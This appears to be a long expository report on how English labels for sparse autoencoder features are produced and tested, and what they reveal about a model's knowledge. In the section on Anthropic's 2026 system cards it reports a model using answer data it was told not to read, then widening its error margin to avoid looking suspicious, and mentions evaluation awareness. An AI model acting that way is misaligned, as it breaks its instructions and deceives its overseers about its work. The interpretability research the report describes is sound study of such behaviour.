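# What English labels for sparse autoencoder features say about a model's knowledge

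## How a feature gets its English label

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that nobody chose or assigned a meaning to. Since 2023, many researchers have tried to make these numbers readable with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that re-express them as the activity of thousands or millions of separate "features". A second language model, or much less often a person, then reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short English label for it, such as "mentions of roofing" or "legal citations". Researchers use the labels to choose which features to turn up or down, to look for hidden biases, and to follow the steps by which a model reaches an answer.

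An English label for a feature might describe something the network knows, or only what an outsider found striking in a few dozen passages. It might also be accurate but useless to anyone who lacks the concepts in it. Much of the disagreement about what readers can learn from labels depends on how features and labels are produced, so this report explains that before turning to the philosophy.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

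A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes new lists from the previous ones, and the last list is used to score every token that might come next. A layer's list for one token is called an activation, and in some layers each number in it is the output of one artificial neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small model in which the layer of interest has 512 neurons, so each activation there is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

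Attempts to label single neurons usually fail, though the neuron seems the natural thing to label. One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. A neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are common. When one of the paper's authors scored neurons for interpretability without knowing what he was scoring, the median neuron got zero, which meant he could not even form a hypothesis about it.

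The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly so. If each feature has its own direction, spread over many neurons, then each neuron responds to many features. Activity along one direction also registers slightly along nearby ones, but this interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. For example, text is rarely both in Korean and an HTTP request, so a neuron can respond to both features with little interference.

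Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to a mix of contexts. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The model therefore predicts better when the neuron responds to two contexts than when it responds to one. Nothing is in superposition here, because the neuron represents only one distinction, though not one a person would have drawn.

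### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

E is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f gives the activity of each feature, and for any one token nearly all its entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

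x̂ = Df + b

Each column of D is a direction of length one, and the columns together are the dictionary. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore an offset plus a weighted sum of directions, each weighted by the activity of its feature. Training adjusts all these numbers so as to make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the activities, multiplied by λ, is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ buys fewer active features at the cost of a rougher copy. (The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise dodge the penalty by making directions longer and activities smaller.)

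A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Let the activation be x = (3, 4), let the dictionary hold d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and set b to zero. Two directions are enough to span a plane, so these three can reconstruct x exactly in many ways. One uses d₁ with activity 3 and d₂ with activity 4, another uses d₃ alone with activity 5, and mixtures of the two also work. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so the losses differ only in the penalty. The activities add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so at λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, and training favours the single feature. Its activity would settle a little below 5, because lowering it to 4.95 reduces the penalty by 0.005 and increases the error by only 0.0025.

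The encoder has to compute this answer in a single pass. If the rows of E copied the dictionary, the three activities would be 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder would add them up to (6, 8), twice the target. The rows (1, −¾), (−4/3, 1) and (2.5, 2.5) work, with an offset of −12.5 for the third feature. They give 0, 0 and 5 on (3, 4), and 5, 0 and 0 on (5, 0). Bricken and colleagues saw the same arrangement in trained SAEs, where the encoder's weights for closely related features tilt away from the dictionary directions so that the features do not activate one another.

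Real dictionaries are larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from 512 neurons, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096 features. Later SAEs have tens of thousands or millions of features. Many replace the penalty with TopK, a simpler rule that keeps the K largest activities for each token and sets the rest to zero. An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so its labels describe parts of an approximation. When Bricken and colleagues put the rebuilt activations from the 4,096-feature dictionary back into the model, they recovered 79% of what the layer contributes to prediction.

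The loss does not reward features for making sense to people, but some of them do. One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Examining individual neurons would not have revealed this feature, because the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

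### From passages to a phrase

Even a clean feature comes out of training as a numbered column in a table. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a numerical value, from a concept, which is a quality that an input has or lacks and that somebody can describe in words. Labelling matches a feature to a concept. People can label small dictionaries by hand, but not millions of features. The common method for those goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who used GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAE features.

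Labeling a feature starts with collecting text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through two models and recorded where each feature was active. The choice of text affects which features get labels, because a feature with no examples gets none. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, about 15% of the features per layer did not activate anywhere in the sample.

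Next, a language model called the explainer receives a selection of examples and a request for a short description. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Bills and colleagues' prompt lists one token per line with its activation beside it. Paulo and colleagues instead show the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths given at the end. One feature was active on "forced to retreat", "quickly circle back" and "will return to about its", among others. The explainer described it as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often a return or reversal.

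The explainer's label summarizes the passages it is given, so the wording depends on which passages are selected. If the explainer is given only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, it tends to write a specific label that fits them but misses passages that activate the feature more weakly. If it is given passages from the whole range of activation, it can write a label that is accurate but too broad to be informative.

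A language model then tests the label by predicting how active the feature will be on each token of new text, using the label but none of the examples. Bricken and colleagues, following Bills and colleagues' approach, showed the explainer 49 examples per feature and then asked for 540 predictions, covering 60 other examples of nine tokens each. The label score is the correlation between the predicted and true activities. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and a score around 0 means the label didn't help.

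When a label is scored by the correlation between the activity it predicts and the feature's true activity, it can score very well even if it describes only the feature's strongest use and leaves out another. Suppose a feature's true activities on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the predictions from its label are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The predictions miss one of the two tokens on which the feature was active, but the Pearson correlation is still 0.875.

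Paulo and colleagues object that earlier practice hardly tested labels on passages where the feature is inactive. An SAE feature is active on less than 0.01% of the relevant passages, so a label should mainly be judged by whether it separates the passages where the feature is active from those where it is not. They propose two yes-or-no tests that take little compute. In "detection", the scoring model predicts which whole passages activate the feature; in "fuzzing", it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it. A label that names the right word but not the right context can pass fuzzing and do badly on detection, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the older simulation score and 0.59 for detection. The scores therefore only partly track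 human judgement, and the human raters were themselves judging how well a phrase fits some passages.

Labeling a million features this way costs about $200, by Paulo and colleagues' estimate, and hardly anyone reads the labels one by one. Their quality is also uneven. In its own summary of the GPT-2 work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the neuron labels scored poorly and that just over 1,000, about one neuron in 300, scored at least 0.8. SAE features do much better than neurons on the same kind of test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes Neuronpedia, a widely used public library of features, as still relying on Bills and colleagues' method, with the small model GPT-4o mini writing the default labels.

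### What the examples leave out

Certain text makes a feature active, and its activity makes certain next tokens more or less likely. In the standard pipeline, the label is based only on the text that makes the feature active, not on what the activity then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Its activity could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would be perfect by the usual score in either case, but it wouldn't show which job the neuron does.

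In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but that raises the probability of words to do with war. Neither fact describes the feature well alone. Together they suggest a feature for war in its figurative social uses, as in trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars. A label based only on the sentences that activate the feature would have been "business competition", and a person who relied on that label when amplifying the feature would have got unexpected output.

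Researchers can supplement a label based on a feature's inputs with one based on its effect on the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, then lists the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Another amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more likely. In a hand-checked sample of 100 features whose labels had passed both input and output tests, the two labels were similar for 41 features. They described different but complementary aspects for 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label for another 23, and the two had no clear relation for 13. Because the sample included only features that had been labelled successfully, the share of agreement among all features could easily be lower.

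Paulo and colleagues report a feature that raises the probability of words connected with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. A feature can therefore get a poor label score because its label was based on the activating text, even if its effect on the model's output is easy to describe.

The standard pipeline usually ignores a feature's effect on the model's output, but there are exceptions. Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer the tokens that each feature promotes and suppresses along with the passages. Newer methods change more of the pipeline. *SAGE* (2025) has an agent propose several descriptions and test them on the model, on the grounds that labels written in a single pass often go untested. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) skips the examples and trains a language model to put a feature's direction into words. It still relies on the outside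 reader's vocabulary, because its training data consists of existing Neuronpedia labels, filtered for quality, and one of its main measures is agreement with such labels.

### Four features on one word

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026), a philosopher of language, asks whether word meanings could be built from features. He uses both human and automated labels to examine the features active on one token, "growing", in a sentence near the start of *Moby Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". Of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, only four have activations on "growing" that round to at least 0.01.

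| Feature | Strength (% of maximum) | Human label | Automated label (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| #347 | 45.44 | "grow"/"grown" | "Grow" and its inflections, more strongly where something literally increases in size or quantity; more weakly, words like "rise" and "expand" |
| #3962 | 15.02 | Words predicting me/myself/I ? | First-person pronouns, actions, and adverbs about the passage of time |
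| #3139 | 12.43 | Word endings with "-ing" | Verbs ending in "-ing", more strongly for common verbs |
| #3663 | 8.29 | Physical/human-body-related verbs | Words for physical actions and states that involve force or effort |

The two columns of labels describe somewhat different features when compared row by row. At a glance, though, the four fit the word rather well, since it is a form of "grow", it ends in "-ing", the narrator is talking about himself, and a mouth is involved.

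The human label for #347 names a word, and the automated label adds a preferred sense of that word. A man growing grim is not getting larger, so a reader using the automated label would expect middling activity here, which is what the table shows. One token cannot confirm that label, but the label is specific enough to be proved wrong. The labels for #3139 differ less. "Morning" has the ending but is not a verb, so a reader would expect activity on it from the human label but not from the automated one.

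The two labels for #3962 describe different sides of the feature. The human label, "Words predicting me/myself/I", is about what comes next, and its author was unsure enough to leave a question mark. The automated label is mostly about the words on which the feature is active, although it also includes promoted tokens such as "myself" and "lately" as evidence. Grindrod thinks the human label misses a subtlety. He takes the feature to respond to verbs that concern the passage of time and apply to the first person, which fits "growing" in this sentence well. His description is also tidier than the automated label he is reading, because in trying to understand that label he has turned a list into a concept. The label lists pronouns, actions and time adverbs as separate kinds of trigger, and describes the feature's responses at low activity as more or less random.

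For #3663, Grindrod went back to the examples. The automated label mentions force and effort, but growing grim takes neither. The passages with the highest activity include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", so he suggests that the feature responds to verbs that have a body part as subject or object, and that the automated label is partly wrong. This favours the human label. However, Grindrod does not discuss the fact that the model reads from left to right and has not yet reached "mouth" at "growing", so "mouth" cannot be what activates the feature there. The model may already be giving some weight to a bodily continuation, in which case the feature is better described by what it predicts, or activity at 8% of maximum may be noise.

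Grindrod chose this token because it was clean. He notes that usually more features are active, including some that are hard to connect with the word's meaning, and the model has only one layer. If labels leave this much open in a favourable case from so small a model, features in larger models will not be easier to label. The choice of label is not arbitrary, though, since each of these disagreements suggests a passage that somebody could run through the model to see which label better predicts the feature's activity. Such a test would not show whether the label also expresses something the model knows.

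### "More than we can tell"

That further question resembles an older one about people. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is recognizing a face. Most of us can pick out a friend in a crowd of thousands but can't say how we recognize them. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge and have competing theories of it, but Polanyi's statement is ambiguous in a way that matters for sparse autoencoder features.

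Polanyi's claim that we can know more than we can tell could mean that no speaker, with any vocabulary and any amount of time, could put some knowledge into words for anyone. It could also mean, much more weakly, that the knower cannot tell it here, to these people, with the words and tools at hand. Polanyi's own example supports both readings. He mentions that the police had begun to give witnesses a collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble the face. The kit let the witness convey a face he could not convey without it. Yet he still had to recognise which nose was right, and the kit did not help him say how he did that.

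OpenAI says that some neurons might represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". People can make up a missing word, but they might never understand some concepts, and it can be hard for a long time to tell which problem they face. Bricken and colleagues had three features for base64, a scheme for writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. One responded mostly to letters and one to digits, while the third seemed to follow no rule. Then the researchers noticed that it favoured a token that decodes to a row of spaces, and they worked out that the feature responds to base64 strings that encode plain text. They could then give it a label that makes sense to readers who know what base64 is.

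There are four views of what labels do. On the reporting view, a good label describes what the model itself represents, so one of the two labels for #3663 may describe the model more accurately than the other. On the projection view, a label mainly reflects the concepts and tools of whoever produced it, and only to a small extent the model. On the practice-relative view, a label makes something explicit only for readers who share the skills, vocabulary and standards needed to use it, and among those readers it can be right or wrong. On the inexpressibility view, which takes Polanyi's slogan in its strong sense, some of what a network has learned cannot be put into words for any reader. Someone could hold this last view about a few features and the reporting view about the rest.

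## The view that labels report what the model represents

On the reporting view, a label is a claim about the model that can be true. Holders of the view accept that many labels are poor, but they think that when researchers have tested a feature properly, a phrase such as "Arabic script" names something the model represents. Bricken and colleagues, who supply much of the evidence, are more cautious. They call themselves agnostic on whether a model is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they think their results suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models.

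### Testing the label "Arabic script"

Bricken and colleagues tested this label with a measure of Arabic script that did not depend on anyone's impression of the examples. The script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so they could estimate how much more likely a token is to appear in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

They first checked specificity, which is whether Arabic script is present when the feature is active. The share of Arabic script is 98% when the feature is highly active and 25% when it is barely active. They also checked sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the script is present. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature was active on exactly those five. Over 40 million tokens,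 the feature's activity and the Unicode measure had a correlation of 0.74.

The researchers also tested how the feature affects the model's output. An SAE is trained only on activations, without information about how the rest of the network uses them, so an effect on output that fits the label is independent support for it. The feature's direction raises the scores of Arabic characters and of the half-characters that the model combines to form them. When the researchers subtracted the feature during a short Arabic passage, the model got worse at predicting every Arabic token in it. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the continuation matched the label.

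The reporting view combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the feature is real, meaning that its direction picks out a regularity in the network and is not an accident of the SAE. The second is that the model uses the feature in producing output. The third is that the English label gives the feature's content. The subtraction experiment is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but it would have had the same result if the right label were "Arabic language". The feature's activity on Persian and Urdu favours "script". The 98% figure would be just as high if the rest of the network did not use the feature.

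The case that a label gives a feature's content is strongest when the label predicts the feature's activity better than a rival description does. Bricken and colleagues compared a feature for DNA sequences with a mechanical rule for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The two mostly matched. In all but two of the sampled mismatches, the text was DNA that the rule had missed, for example because it had spaces between the triplets. "DNA" was therefore a better description than "strings of A, T, C and G", although applying the rule requires no knowledge of biology.

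The researchers hand-picked those features because they were easy to test. For a broader check, they had a language model use labels to judge whether a feature or neuron promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The model that wrote the labels had already seen some of the promoted tokens, so this test is less independent than the ones on Arabic script.

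### A distinction nobody was looking for

Interpreters sometimes find distinctions they did not bring with them, which should not happen if labels reflected only the interpreters' concepts. The best-known example is the base64 features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries. In the smallest dictionary, with 512 features, one feature covers all base64 strings. In the dictionary with 4,096, they are divided among features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. The researchers had not expected the strings to be divided at all.

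The feature for digits promotes nearly the same next tokens as the feature for letters, except that it promotes digits much less. This is because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, joins neighbouring digits into one token. If a token in a base64 string is a single digit, the next token will not be a digit, so a model that distinguishes digits from letters can predict the next token better.

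The feature for encoded plain text is stronger evidence, because the researchers saw its pattern of activity before they had a label that fit. Once they had a guess, they checked it by running the strings that most activated each of the three features through a standard decoder. The strings for this feature contained stretches that decoded to readable characters, and none of the strings for the other two did. The guess could have failed this test, however much the researchers wanted it to be right.

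This is evidence against the idea that labels are only projection, but it is weaker evidence that the label gives the whole content of the feature. The researchers already had the concept of "base64 that encodes plain text", and they kept looking until one of their concepts fitted. Someone who had never heard of base64 would have concluded that the feature followed "no obvious rule".

The distinction might also come from the training text and show up in the activations even if the network has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the numbers but destroys what the model has learned, and trained an SAE on the resulting network. Many of its features respond to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others respond to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find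 labels for them that made much sense. So the text and the SAE do not seem to produce features like the base64 ones without a trained network, although the researchers again judged for themselves what made sense.

*Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a commentary on the team's next paper, calls it "a big deal that this allows you to be surprised". The usual alternative is a linear probe, a direction computed from examples a researcher has already sorted by some concept. A probe may or may not find that concept, but it will not reveal a different one.

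### The Golden Gate Bridge and steering

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the network. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, defined as never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

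One feature in the largest dictionary is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds more weakly to similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese. This feature had the highest average activity of any feature in every language. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

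If the feature had been active only on English text, "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'" would have described it as well as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Its activity on Greek sentences and photographs of the bridge rules out the first description. These results don't show how reliably the feature responds when the bridge comes up, and Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring this for abstract features.

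They then steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its highest observed activity, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues consider such results compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the features, with good reason. They had based the labels only on text where a feature is active, and they intervened where it was not. If a label only summarized the text it was based on, there would be no reason to expect it to predict the result.

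Steering supports the claim about use less directly than it seems to. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum activation puts the network in a state that no ordinary text produces, so the experiment shows how the direction can affect the output, not how it normally does. Subtracting a feature where it is naturally active, as with Arabic script, is a more relevant test. The steered model's monologue as the bridge also doesn't help us choose between the labels "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "famous sights of San Francisco, above all the bridge". Researchers who repeated steering experiments on an open model also found the effects fragile.

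There is better evidence for the label of a feature for code errors, because Templeton and colleagues tried to rule out alternatives. They first saw the feature active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not on misspellings in English prose, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general typo detector. It was active on division by zero too, so it wasn't limited to typos. As the label would lead one to expect, raising the feature on a correct program made the model invent an error message, and lowering it on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have had without the fault. The researchers have not shown that the feature covers all code errors, and they suspect that many features together represent such errors.

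Even if every label were accurate, the labels would leave out some of what the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model may represent a borough through a combination of broader features, so a missing label doesn't mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Whether separately trained models arrive at the same features

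The argument from convergence is that if the same feature appears in two separately trained networks, interpreters are unlikely to have merely read it into one of them. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model on the same data from a different random start. It had a counterpart to the Arabic feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They describe two models with the same design and training data as the most minimal case of convergence.

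In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters, each from a different family (Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma). Each model keeps its own encoder, decoder and directions, but the numbered features are shared. When each model independently selects 128 features for the same stretch of text, the four selections have 59 features in common on average. The activity of a typical shared feature has a correlation of 0.785 between models, far higher than the researchers got by training separate SAEs and matching their features afterwards.

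Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewarded the encoders for choosing the same features and giving them similar activity. Separately trained SAEs disagree on most features, even on the same data. But training did not reward the features for having the same meaning in each model, and labels still carried over fairly well. Labels that identified their feature clearly in at least one model, with a score of 0.9 or more, averaged 0.85 across the four models. Only about 17% of the labels met that standard, so the result covers only the clearest features.

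Ognev and colleagues also attached a model released after they had finished the dictionary, training only a new encoder and decoder for it. The frozen set of features worked about as well for this model as an SAE of its own. Training again pushed the new encoder to select the same features as the older models' encoders. But an encoder only computes weighted sums and discards the negative ones, so it can't match those selections unless the new model's activations already contain the distinctions in an easily readable form. This seems to me the strongest evidence that the features are real.

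Scores for how well a label fits the text that activates a feature correlate at about 0.9 between models, but scores for how well the label fits the feature's effect on output correlate at only 0.37.

Other work suggests that SAEs bring out what different networks have in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares models by checking whether inputs that are close neighbours in one are also close neighbours in the other. It finds that, by this measure, SAE features usually agree better across models than the raw activations they come from, especially between models that handle different kinds of input, such as images and text.

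*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) provides the best evidence against reading much into convergence. It compared language models on 800 reasoning problems, using a measure that is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. Pairs of trained models averaged 0.612, while pairs of untrained models with random weights averaged 0.864. Similarity between networks can therefore come from their architecture and shared inputs, without any learning. Among trained models, similarity was 0.875 in the layers that process the problem and 0.274 in the layers after the model's decision begins to form.

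Usama and Chang measured whole activations, not SAE features, so their result does not overturn the matches between features. Bricken and colleagues could make good sense only of the features in their shuffled network that respond to a single token. Untrained networks may well share features of that kind, but probably not ones like the feature for encoded plain text. Matching features between two shuffled networks would be a more decisive control. Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model to detect whether its answer will be correct also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy, but removing the information it relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers. The probe was only about three percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, so there may not have been much shared information to remove.

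Finding the same pattern in different models also doesn't settle what a feature represents. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that very different language models, and even older word embeddings, represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10. An interpreter might label the pattern that repeats every 2 "odd or even" in all of these models, but only some of them arrange the numbers so that a linear classifier can tell odd from even.

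### How Anthropic words its labels in 2026

Anthropic has continued to use labelled features to examine its models since the two papers on monosemanticity. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the document that describes the model's testing, Anthropic says it "experimented with" SAE features and other methods "as practical tools". *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of Anthropic's informal research notes, describes SAEs as valuable for characterizing safety-related behaviour but many of their features as "boring", because they concern syntax or particular words. This slightly favours the reporting view, since interpreters who made up their findings would presumably have made them more interesting.

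The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) treats labels as evidence of what the model represents. In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but an overly broad search accidentally returned the answer. The model submitted the number anyway and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reports that features associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. While the model reasoned that it had done nothing on purpose, features related to "theft rationalization" were active, "suggesting" that it regarded this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse.

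Anthropic presents the labels in these episodes as findings, and only the conclusion about the model's attitude as a hypothesis. It does print examples and promoted tokens for features, so readers can check some of the wording. But a feature that responds to people excusing a theft might be active because the subject has come up, whether or not the excuse is sincere. Templeton and colleagues warned in 2024 that knowing about lies is different from lying. Similarly, a label that correctly identifies the topic doesn't establish what the model is doing.

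An intervention could help close that gap. Anthropic intervened on the model's apparent awareness of being tested, using directions computed from contrasting prompts instead of SAE features. Suppressing these directions in an early version of the model led to moderately more misbehaviour. In two other episodes, SAE features and a second method suggested unspoken reasoning about being graded, but Anthropic states that it did not test whether that reasoning affected the output.

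## The view that labels project human concepts onto the model

The projection view is consistent with nearly every experimental result that supports the reporting view. A feature can be active on Arabic text, and subtracting it can make a model worse at Arabic, even if "Arabic script" doesn't describe what the model has learned. The phrase comes from the interpreter, who knew it before looking at the model and might have used it for anything that behaved roughly that way.

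There are three arguments for this view. One is that a feature's examples always fit more than one label. Another is that an SAE can rebuild an activation from parts that have no meaning. The last is that English may lack words for the distinctions a model makes. The arguments are independent, so answering one may not answer the others.

### Quine's "gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a language that nobody has translated. A white rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes when the speaker agrees. If the speaker says no to a white cloth and to a pig, the linguist can rule out "White" and "Animal".

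However, neither pointing nor any number of such questions will separate "rabbit" from "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because wherever there is one of these there are also the others. The linguist would have to translate "the same" before he could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one a minute ago, which would be true of the rabbit but not of the stage. If he translates the speaker's phrase as "a stage of the same animal as", the answers also fit "rabbit stage".

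Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist lacks evidence. *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, a Sacramento State teaching handout, calls the stronger claim indeterminacy and the weaker one underdetermination. Philosophers still dispute indeterminacy. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) lists counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor and tries to repair the argument.

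Quine accepted that some translation is ordinary science. For him, the claim that speakers agree to "Gavagai" in the situations where English speakers would agree to "Rabbit" is a hypothesis that can be false. A label that only predicts when a feature is active is the same kind of hypothesis. The indeterminacy of translation casts doubt on the further claim that the label gives the feature's content.

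Quine also noticed that the linguist settles on "rabbit" because English has a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages, and because the linguist assumes that the speakers are like him. Explainer models have a similar bias. Their instructions ask for a short description, so they will tend to choose a concept that English can express in a few words, and the label will depend partly on English vocabulary.

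### Ten passages and three labels

Suppose a feature is active on "mg" in ten passages like "Take ibuprofen, 200 mg", "Chew calcium carbonate, 500 mg" and "Inject glucagon, 1 mg". An explainer could reasonably label it "doses of medicine", "amounts in milligrams" or "instructions to use a measured amount", because each label fits all ten passages.

The usual test might not separate them. If the scoring model sees 50 more prescriptions and 50 passages about football, each label gives the right answer 100 times out of 100. The passages that would separate the labels are near misses, which fit some of the labels and not others:

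| New passage | "doses of medicine" | "amounts in milligrams" | "instructions to use a measured amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sodium in one egg, 60 mg" | inactive | active | inactive |
| "Inject insulin, 10 units" | active | inactive | active |
| "Stir in butter, 30 g" | inactive | inactive | active |

Each label predicts a different pattern, so three short passages are enough to choose between them. If the feature is inactive on all three, a narrower label such as "doses of medicine in milligrams" becomes more likely. This part of the problem is ordinary underdetermination, which researchers can reduce by writing better tests.

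Other labels would remain possible whatever passage was tested. One is "mentions of doses of medicine", because a model that receives only text encounters doses only through mentions of them. Pictures would help a little, just as they ruled out "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'" for Templeton and colleagues' feature. But a photograph of a pill is still a depiction, so "mentions or depictions of doses" would remain possible. So would "parts of a course of treatment", if a single dose counts as a course of one.

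Looking at what the rest of the network does with the feature would not by itself settle whether it means "dose" or "part of a course". To find that a later part of the network counts two doses as two things, or as one course, a researcher would first have to label that part as "counting". The researcher could adjust this label to keep either description of the feature, just as the linguist could adjust his translation of "the same".

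If no passage or intervention can distinguish two labels for a feature, both lead to the same decisions about whether to turn that feature down. But the choice between them matters a great deal for the claim that the model knows something about medicine, rather than about how people write about medicine.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that an SAE has a fixed number of features and no rule about how similar they may be. This can make labelling harder in practice, because neighbouring features that each make sense alone may have no clear boundary between them. A dictionary might contain one feature for doses and another for pharmacists' instructions, and an explainer could give both the same label.

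### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran into this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before *Towards Monosemanticity*. BERT is an older language model from Google, and the version they studied turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They picked individual neurons in its last layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most.

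On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to be about songs, since the sentences that activated it most asked what particular songs mean. On sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as a Battle of Britain pilot ramming a German bomber. In the printed examples from novels, a character takes out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have labelled the neuron confidently, with no reason to doubt the label.

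The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets from random directions in BERT's space, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Across four collections of text, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

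Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each collection. Within a region, nearby sentences resemble one another, so the top ten for any direction tend to look alike. People also see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

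The study found some evidence that directions can have meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became either steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four collections. If the collections were independent, chance alone would produce this in fewer than one pair in ten million.

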